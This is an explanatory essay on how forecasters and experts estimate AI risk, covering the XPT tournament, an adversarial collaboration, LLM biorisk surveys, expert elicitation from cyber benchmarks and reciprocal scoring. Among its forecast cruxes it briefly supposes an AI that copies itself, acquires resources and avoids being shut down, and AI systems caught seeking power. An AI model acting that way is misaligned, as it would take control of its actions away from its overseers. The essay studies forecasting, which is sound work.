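Part of the disagreement may be about ethics rather than forecasting. Carlsmith regards the catastrophe step as largely an ethical question, and says this makes him less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on it. Replacing their 40% for that step with his 95% raises the product of their probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%, which is still a tenth of his.

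The superforecasters' median overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their median estimates for the steps. They could all still have been consistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. If each forecaster is worried about a different step, the median for every step can be low even though everyone's own product is higher. They may also have adjusted their overall estimates for the weaknesses of the method.

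Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AI risk using a simpler split. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, which multiply to 2.4%. The later deadline could explain why this is higher than 1%. They also gave AGI by 2070 only half the probability they gave Carlsmith's power-seeking systems, which is harder to explain. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ, but he isn't sure they differ enough to justify the gap.

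### Biological risk and a condition that came true early

Conditions are more useful when we can find out fairly soon whether they hold. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk from large language models (LLMs). Of the experts, 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. According to a news story carried by Wish Pittsburgh, the survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025.

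Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some level of ability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's estimate was 0.3% with no assumption about AI. It rose to 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

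The median respondent didn't expect AI to match such a team until after 2030. Williams and colleagues had virologists take the test for comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached this level by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

Suppose one expert gave both median answers, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the test. The overall figure is a weighted average of the expert's estimates for AI passing and failing, so this expert can't have put more than a 20% chance on AI passing by early 2026, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The low overall estimate therefore relied partly on the expectation that AI would probably fail, which was out of date by the time Williams and colleagues published in July 2025.

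The experts wouldn't necessarily say 1.5% now. They thought the test was very hard, so they may have imagined that any AI able to pass it would be far more capable in general than o3 was. Passing a test is weaker evidence of danger if the test turns out to be easier than expected.

A later experiment supports this caution. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial of whether LLMs helped 153 novices with basic laboratory tasks. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of novices with only the internet would complete all three main tasks, compared with 27% of those who also had LLMs. The real figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Forecasters therefore overestimated how much mid-2025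 AI would help people in a laboratory, although in the earlier study they had underestimated how well AI would do on a test.

After 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They still thought such trials were relevant. They said their median estimate would be 0.7%, about double the original 0.3%, if a repeat found that LLMs raised success rates fivefold, from 5% to 25%.

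Williams and colleagues also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. With protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the median forecast fell to 0.4%. The difference is an estimate, based only on opinion, of how much the safeguards would reduce the risk. Nobody can check the forecast for whichever policy governments don't adopt.

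### From test scores to risk estimates

AI companies and researchers constantly test models, but the scores don't measure the probability of harm. Some recent projects ask expert panels to estimate that probability from the scores.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) started with a model of cyberattacks on large companies. The model multiplies the number of criminal groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chances of success at three stages, and the damage from a successful attack. They asked experts about only one stage, creating and deploying malicious software. Forecasters in another project had estimated a 25% chance of success at this stage without AI.

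The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated how likely the attackers were to succeed if that task was the hardest their LLM could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss the group's answers, and two and a half to revise their own.

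The panel put the chance of success at one stage of an attack at 30–35% with the LLMs of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with an LLM that could solve the hardest tasks. In this model of an attack, doubling the chance of success at one stage doubles the expected damage if nothing else changes. A better LLM would probably help at other stages too, so the panel's estimate can't show the full effect.

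The panel was also very small. Murray and colleagues invited twenty people, and seven answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misread what to estimate. The remaining experts disagreed widely. This was a pilot, and it is better evidence that the method is workable than that the risk is 40% or 65%.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the approach to whole risk models, which often have tens of unknown quantities. Experts estimate each one at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess and a range, then discuss their answers and estimate again. A model with twenty unknowns would need a hundred estimates in each round, so the experts answer in their own time over a longer period.

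A simpler alternative is for one researcher to build the model and ask others to check it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combined historical cases with expert judgement to estimate the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The estimate rose from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates the necessary laboratory skill and also helped them plan. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave similar medians, but they had seen the author's model, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

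### Dividing up the disagreement among economists

Two economists may disagree about growth in 2050 because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect the same progress but disagree about its effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey designed to separate these explanations. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the economists and AI experts contacted finished it.

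Participants assigned probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also forecast economic outcomes, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one in turn. The slow and rapid scenarios resemble those in LEAP's ninth wave. All three scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Their median forecasts of annual US economic growth over the five years to 2030 were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. Weighting these by the probabilities gives about 2.5%, the same as their median forecast without assuming any particular pace of progress. This match is reassuring, although Karger and colleagues had asked participants to reconsider answers that didn't fit together.

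Even with rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55%, but roughly half of the fall would be due to causes other than AI, such as an ageing population.

To divide up the disagreement, Karger and colleagues measured the *variance* of the forecasts, the average squared distance from the mean. It has a useful property: the total equals the average variance within the scenarios plus the variance between the scenarios' means. Each of those can then be split again, into the uncertainty in each person's own answers and the differences between people. For growth to 2030, the economists' forecasts divide as follows:

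| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| What happens within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. Nearly all of the disagreement between economists is about growth within a given scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about AI's economic effects, contrary to Cunningham, who wrote in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

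A rough calculation shows why the scenarios contribute so little. If rapid progress has a 14% chance and adds about one percentage point to expected growth, the variance between it and the other two scenarios is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12 squared percentage points. That is around 5% of the total variance, which was about 2.2.

The result therefore depends on the economists' belief that even very capable AI would have a modest effect on growth. Suppose one person gives rapid progress a 5% chance and another gives it 25%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, their growth forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. If it adds twenty points, as some theorists of explosive growth might expect, their forecasts differ by four points. Disagreement about AI's abilities could easily be the main reason forecasts differ among people who expect such large effects.

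Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement within scenarios may be about AI itself. Each scenario combines mental and physical abilities, so two economists could both assume rapid progress but imagine different machines. Participants' written explanations suggest this problem was limited, since those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

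The forecasts for 2050 are harder to interpret. The scenarios only describe AI in 2030, so economists can still disagree about progress over the following two decades, and the calculation counts that as disagreement about economic effects. For the share of adults in the labour force, disagreement within scenarios grows from 12% of the variance in 2030 to 40% in 2050. Some of this increase could be disagreement about how good AI will be by 2050.

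## Whether discussion brought forecasters closer together

Splitting a forecast into parts can show where two people disagree, but not whether they would still disagree after discussing it. We might expect discussion to resolve the disagreement. If both are honest and can ask each other for reasons, one may discover something they had missed, or they should at least find out what they weigh differently.

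The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people can't disagree if they reason perfectly from evidence, had identical probabilities before they saw any, and openly know each other's current probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which summarises the theorem, warns that the identical starting point is a doubtful assumption in real disputes.

People can learn the same thing from a discussion and still end up further apart. Suppose one person gives extinction a 0.38% chance and another gives it 3%, and both accept that a new argument doubles the odds. Their forecasts rise to about 0.76% and 5.8%, so the gap between them nearly doubles in percentage points even though they agree on what the argument is worth. Forecasts alone can therefore show whether people failed to agree, but not whether they left the discussion without understanding why the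 other side thinks as it does.

### Four months of debate in the XPT

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The experts came from several fields, and about 30 were AI experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reverses the numbers of superforecasters and experts, but her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so more than 80 must have taken part.

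Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
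3. The organisers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for another revision.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and revised a last time.

Everyone forecast the main risks to humanity, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing, and produced more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners got cash prizes. The organisers also paid people for predicting each other's long-range answers, since nobody could check those answers against events.

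These are the median forecasts for AI. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
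| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

After the discussion, the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was still eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was true even of the most active participants. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that when the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most still didn't want to change their answers.

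This finding covers only the long-range questions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that too few people had given both early and late answers to the shorter-range questions for the institute to measure convergence on them. He considers this a flaw in the project.

### Where the two groups parted

The groups agreed on more than the table suggests. Both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004% by 2100. So the experts didn't give higher estimates for every risk, and where there was a long record to work from, the two groups interpreted it the same way.

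They also had fairly similar expectations of what AI would be able to do. Experts expected an advanced AI system, which the institute defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected it by 2060. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038 and 2050, respectively. The two groups disagreed more about AI's effect on the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

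A survey after the tournament allows a rough check on whether the groups disagreed about risk because they disagreed about dates. Hadshar reports what participants said when they assumed that AGI, meaning here cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, arrives by 2070:

| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, nothing assumed | 0.225% | 2% |
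| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Taking AGI's arrival date as given brought the groups only a little closer, which suggests that the date wasn't their main disagreement. The experts' risk estimate went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Allowing another hundred years for the harm to occur narrowed the gap much more, leaving the experts' estimate a little over twice as high. These figures rest on fewer than 25 AI experts, and the survey defined extinction more loosely than the tournament did. Still, they suggest that many superforecasters thought a disaster was possible but would take longer to follow AGI.

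Forecasters who assume AGI can also disagree about how far AI will go beyond it. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, guessed that about half of the disagreement he saw was about how powerful AI would become this century.

Superforecasters and experts nevertheless both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. The superforecasters ranked AI second, after nuclear weapons, only when asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of the risks.

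### Why so few people moved

Participants' own accounts suggest that weak engagement may be one reason discussion did little to bring forecasters closer together. In reply to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and then waiting, often for more than a week, for comments from teammates, by which time the details had faded. The teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another said they had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed anyone's beliefs, and kept wanting to set up calls. McCluskey, whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions and should have focused on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

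McCluskey did make some progress with one person, who couldn't see how an AI would ever understand causality. He pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and they came to think the problem might be solvable. They probably had several other objections that never came up, so learning this might not have changed their forecast.

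Who took part may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Karger sees possible biases in both directions. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong, which suggests that the superforecasters who did take part were, if anything, more worried than their peers.

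But selection mainly explains why the groups started far apart. It would explain why months of argument failed to bring them together only if the organisers happened to attract people who were hard to persuade.

Participants may also have thought little of each other's judgement. In the last stage they could see the other teams' forecasts, and anyone who considered the other group about as reliable as their own would have moved towards it even without new arguments. Each side had a reasonable basis for doubting the other. An AI expert might doubt that the superforecasters' short-range record carries over to a fast-changing technology. McCluskey hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with, though he met only a fraction of the participants. One former participant also wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness".

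Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, moved towards the XPT forecasters' view after reading their results, although the participants themselves had not moved closer together. He lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to somewhere between 20% and 25%, a bigger change in percentage points than the gap between the XPT's two groups. The skeptics' arguments didn't impress him. He moved only because so many well-qualified people disagreed with him, so his shift towards agreement involved very little learning.

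Karger and colleagues favour confirmation bias as the explanation for why forecasters did not converge. They argue that perfect reasoners weighing weak evidence about the future should have converged, but that people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

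The first observation is weak support, because someone who sincerely believes that dangerous AI is twenty or thirty years away would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is stronger, because after exchanging arguments for months, people not only still disagreed but were wrong about what the others believed. However, this observation concerns only one side, and the skeptics didn't change their forecasts either.

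Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics too. This suggests that participants also disagreed about how fragile civilisation is in general, and a debate about machine learning is unlikely to change their minds about that.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

The institute's next project, the adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023, fixed several of these problems. It took a single topic, chose people who strongly disagreed about it, and had them talk on video calls as well as in writing. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published it in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

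The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group consisted of eleven domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Participants in both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which machines ran a prosperous world and kept humans as pets would not count.

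The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. One or two people changing their minds could have produced that drop, because the median of eleven estimates is one person's answer. It is also unclear whether the arguments caused the drop. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk since GPT-4.

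Weak engagement is a poor explanation for the lack of convergence in this project. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours each, and they summarised the other side's arguments well when the organisers asked them to. Karger doubts that even 1,000 hours would have changed the result. Nobody has tried that, and the concerned participants' median of 31 hours was only about four hours a week. But by the end, the participants clearly understood what they disagreed about.

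The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed partly about timing. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains. But when the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

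The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes within the next thousand years. Most of the gap seems to have disappeared, but the organisers had lengthened the period and widened the list of outcomes, which now included the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The XPT's follow-up survey, which extended only the time frame, suggests that the longer period accounts for a good part of the change. "Skeptic" is a misleading name for someone who sees a 30% chance of disaster, and one skeptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

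The rest of the disagreement was harder to argue about. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas skeptics wanted observed evidence first. Each of these is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the participants had no agreed way to decide which one applies to AI.

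The collaboration, like the XPT, failed to produce agreement, but its participants did learn why they disagreed. Readers who know that the dispute is mostly about how fast events will unfold and how much weight theoretical arguments deserve can at least ask which side has the better case on those questions.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

The participants spent much of their time searching for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100. To judge a candidate question, the organisers needed each person's estimates of the chance of a yes, the risk of catastrophe given a yes, and the risk given a no.

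A good crux is a question whose possible answers would lead to very different estimates. In one of the Forecasting Research Institute's illustrations, a concerned participant starts at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, must equal the original 25%. In an example published with the institute's data, someone's estimate is 3% whether or not a cyberattack kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030, so the question is useless as a crux for that person.

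The same arithmetic limits how much the answer to a question can be expected to bring two people together. If both assign the same probability to a yes, and the same person would be more worried after either answer, the expected gap between them equals their current gap. It can shrink on average only if they disagree about how likely the event is, because then the answer will probably surprise one of them. The XPT's worried and unworried forecasters had made surprisingly similar short-range forecasts, so there was little reason to expect that any question would settle their disagreement by 2030.

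One of the best cruxes was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this only about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding, because that would mean years of progress without these abilities appearing.

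The institute expected this question to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Karger had hoped for a much larger reduction and was sad not to find one.

Measuring the gap in percentage points makes the result look a little worse than it is. Suppose the concerned side gives a yes from METR a 40% chance, and would move from 25% to 34% after a yes or to 19% after a no. (The 40%, 34% and 19% are invented, but they are consistent with each other.) If METR reports a yes, the gap widens from 25 points to 33, even though the skeptics' estimate rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. In relative terms the two sides move closer, with the concerned estimate going from 250 times the skeptical one to 34 times. The tenfold increase would be a serious change of mind for a skeptic, but it narrows the gap by only 0.9 points.

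The other leading cruxes mostly differed between the groups. Concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research and from whether two major powers fought a declared war lasting at least a year, perhaps because a war would speed up investment in AI. Skeptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and from AI systems being caught seeking power in harmful ways. Evidence that changed one group's forecasts would therefore often have little effect on the other's. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its abilities, which much of the public debate is about, were weak cruxes for both groups.

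Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly because a change of mind among people they trust would be a sign of new evidence. That is sensible, but it leaves open what the new evidence would be. And if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, a group can keep its estimate for longer than any of its members would alone.

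Most of these questions don't resolve until 2030. The METR question could resolve yes at any time before its deadline, but it can't resolve no until then, so the concerned group will have to wait longest for the result that would reassure them. The wording may also cause trouble. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that its criteria could describe either an AI that starts new copies of itself when someone shuts one down, or an AI that can break into secured private computing clusters and run across them. The second is much harder, so two sides that read the criteria differently could both claim to have been right.

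Skeptics may respond more readily to results than to arguments. Forecasters who saw the results of Active Site's laboratory trial lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak only slightly, but they were responding to something that had happened, which is what the skeptics in the collaboration said they were waiting for.

The institute leaves open how much a good record on the 2030 questions should count in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to believe. The first evidence is discouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation in the XPT between people's accuracy on short-range questions and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

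## Rewarding forecasts that cannot be checked for decades

XPT participants may have held on to their views partly because no result would soon prove them wrong. Prizes for accuracy do little to help, because a prize for a forecast about 2100 would come too late to matter to most forecasters, and no one would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

### Why an ordinary prize fails

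Suppose an organiser asks whether humanity will be extinct by 2100 and promises each forecaster $100, minus $100 times their Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 25%, and says so, will get $93.75 if humanity survives and $43.75 if it doesn't. By the forecaster's own estimate, that averages $81.25, compared with $75 for answering 0%, so the honest answer has the higher expected payment. But nobody would be alive to collect the $43.75. If humanity survives, an answer of 0% earns the full $100, so forecasters can collect more by reporting a lower risk than they believe.

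The delay would weaken the incentive even without this problem. At 5% interest, a promise of $100 in 2100 was worth about $2 when the XPT took place. Astral Codex Ten reports that some readers wondered whether superforecasters, who are used to prizes and public credit, give low estimates of extinction for this reason. Because feedback is slow, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes also measuring how well forecasters predict each other's judgements.

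Prediction markets can also pay people early. *Mantic Monday*, a forecasting column by Scott Alexander, gives an example in which someone buys a share in a century-long bet on global warming for 50 cents. After ten years of rapid warming, the share trades at 80 cents, and the owner sells it for a 30-cent profit. This works only if evidence emerges gradually. It works less well for extinction, because nobody could collect on a share that pays out if humanity goes extinct, so the share is worth only what the next buyer will give for it.

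### Paying people to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting another skilled group's answers. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. The organiser can pay everyone as soon as the answers are in.

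Suppose each group has one member, Anna in one and Bob in the other. The organiser asks both how likely a pandemic is to kill over 100 million people by 2100, and pays each of them $100 minus ten cents times the square of the gap between their answers in percentage points. Anna researches the question and estimates 30%. She knows that Bob is careful and can read the same studies, so she thinks he is equally likely to say 24% or 36%. If she answers 30%, she will be six points off either way and earn $96.40. If she answers 20%, she will earn $86.40 on average. Her own estimate is also her best guess of Bob's answer, so she expects to earn the most by reporting it, and Bob can reason the same way about her.

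Karger and colleagues set this out in a formal model. Each forecaster does some research and gets an imperfect but unbiased estimate of the truth. She cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the other forecasters' average, with weight π, which depends on the size of the prize. Her best answer is a weighted average:

answer = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

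If the others also report unbiased estimates, her own estimate is the best guess for both terms, so she should report it whatever the weights are. A larger prize also gives her a reason to do more research, since a more precise estimate tends to be closer to everyone else's.

*Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning an answer that people can converge on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. Other answers can be Schelling points too. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero deaths, or all copy a figure from a quick Google search, and none would gain by being the only one to do serious work. These answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the work, provided that careful research leads everyone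 to the same figure, which is a strong assumption for a question like human extinction.

The formal model also assumes that forecasters have no shared expectations before they start. Suppose a famous report puts the risk of the pandemic at 10%. Anna's research points to 30%, and she gives the two equal weight, so she believes 20%. She therefore expects Bob's research to point to about 20%, which he will average with the report's 10% to get 15%. If she cares only about the prize, she should answer 15%. But Bob can make the same calculation and lower his own answer, which brings her best answer down to 12.5%, then 11.25%, and eventually 10%, so both forecasters end up repeating the report even though they did diligent research. If both care as much about the truth as about the prize, Anna's answer settles at about 17%, still below the 20% she believes. Well-known estimates of AI risk, such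 as ESPAI's 5%, could have the same effect.

Private knowledge causes a similar problem. If Anna has read an important article in a language that few forecasters know, she loses money by using it unless Bob has read it too. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. Even a large team doesn't solve the problem for secrets, because an employee who has seen an AI company's unreleased model can't expect the other team to find out about it.

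Forecasters might also expect the other group to be biased and adjust their answers to match, or agree on answers with a friend in the other group. Karger and colleagues would recruit people with strong records, keep team membership anonymous and monitor the discussions. These measures make cheating harder but don't stop an honest team from sharing a mistake.

### Testing the method

To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people on 4 and 5 June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including oil prices, Covid cases and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned people to three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. One group competed to be closest to what happened, and another to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the organisers drew the winners by lot. The table gives each group's median error relative to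 the lottery group's average.

| Basis for the prizes | People | Error of the central forecast | Error across five points of the forecast range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against outcomes on central forecasts, and both did better than the lottery. People under reciprocal scoring also worked slightly longer, a median of 44 minutes compared with 37 in the lottery group. They did somewhat worse on the measure that covers the whole range, but that measure favours narrow ranges even when wide ones are justified, so the difference is only weak evidence against the method.

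A more important limitation of the experiment is that the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what happened on 30 June. People under reciprocal scoring were therefore predicting forecasts that would themselves be checked against the outcome. On a question about 2100, the other group's forecasts cannot be checked in time to reward accuracy. The experiment shows that people will work hard to predict a well-informed panel, but it does not show that two panels predicting each other will forecast accurately.

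A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predict US Covid deaths, both as things stood and under 13 hypothetical policies, such as a federal mask mandate. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Some of the ranking fits later research. For example, the forecasters ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people low. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order above every other single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked.

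The teams' forecasts of total deaths, which we can check, were much too low. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but the US had recorded nearly 317,000 deaths by 29 September. The typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of a total above 300,000. The forecasts of how much each policy would help could still be good, but we can't tell that from the teams' agreement.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported what they believed. The other seven said their forecasts had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven forecasters also said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate".

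Scoring people on how well they predict others' forecasts may be more useful for identifying good forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that these scores have proved almost as effective for this as scores against real results. Hadshar also cites evidence that they correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but says it is unclear whether they do so on long-range ones.

### How the XPT used it

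The XPT used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. They were scored on how well they predicted those two groups' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute also explored bonuses for people who both predicted others well and wrote persuasive explanations.

Asking participants for their own forecast separately from their prediction of others' forecasts solves part of the honesty problem. Someone who believes 10% but expects the superforecasters to say 0.5% can report both figures without hurting their chance of a prize. But the XPT's figures for extinction by 2100 are therefore medians of forecasts that nobody was rewarded for getting right. The prizes gave participants a reason to study the question and each other's arguments, and the organisers had to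 hope that this effort would also improve the participants' own forecasts.

The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the distant future, we should move our estimates towards the lower figures.

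These results are weak support for that conclusion, partly because the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts, but superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot.

People also tend to assume that others think as they do, and Karger and colleagues saw signs of this among the XPT's strongest believers in AI risk. An expert who puts the risk at 0.24% and makes this mistake will still predict the superforecasters' 0.38% quite well, while one who puts it at 20% will be far off and lose points.

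### What LEAP's 23% meant

LEAP used a related method in its first wave in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute showed panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It then asked them to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The institute can count the votes then and score the forecasts. The voters will have lived through the period they are judging, so their judgments are a better target for prediction than those of the XPT's forecasters, who knew no more about 2100 than anyone else.

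On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one. But the institute's report and its announcement of LEAP said that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. An expected share of votes isn't a probability, as these two imaginary panelists show:

| | Anna | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of moderate progress | 90% | 77% |
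| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 23% |
| Share of votes for "rapid" if progress is moderate | 20% | 0% |
| Share of votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | 50% | 100% |
| Expected share of votes for "rapid" | 23% | 23% |

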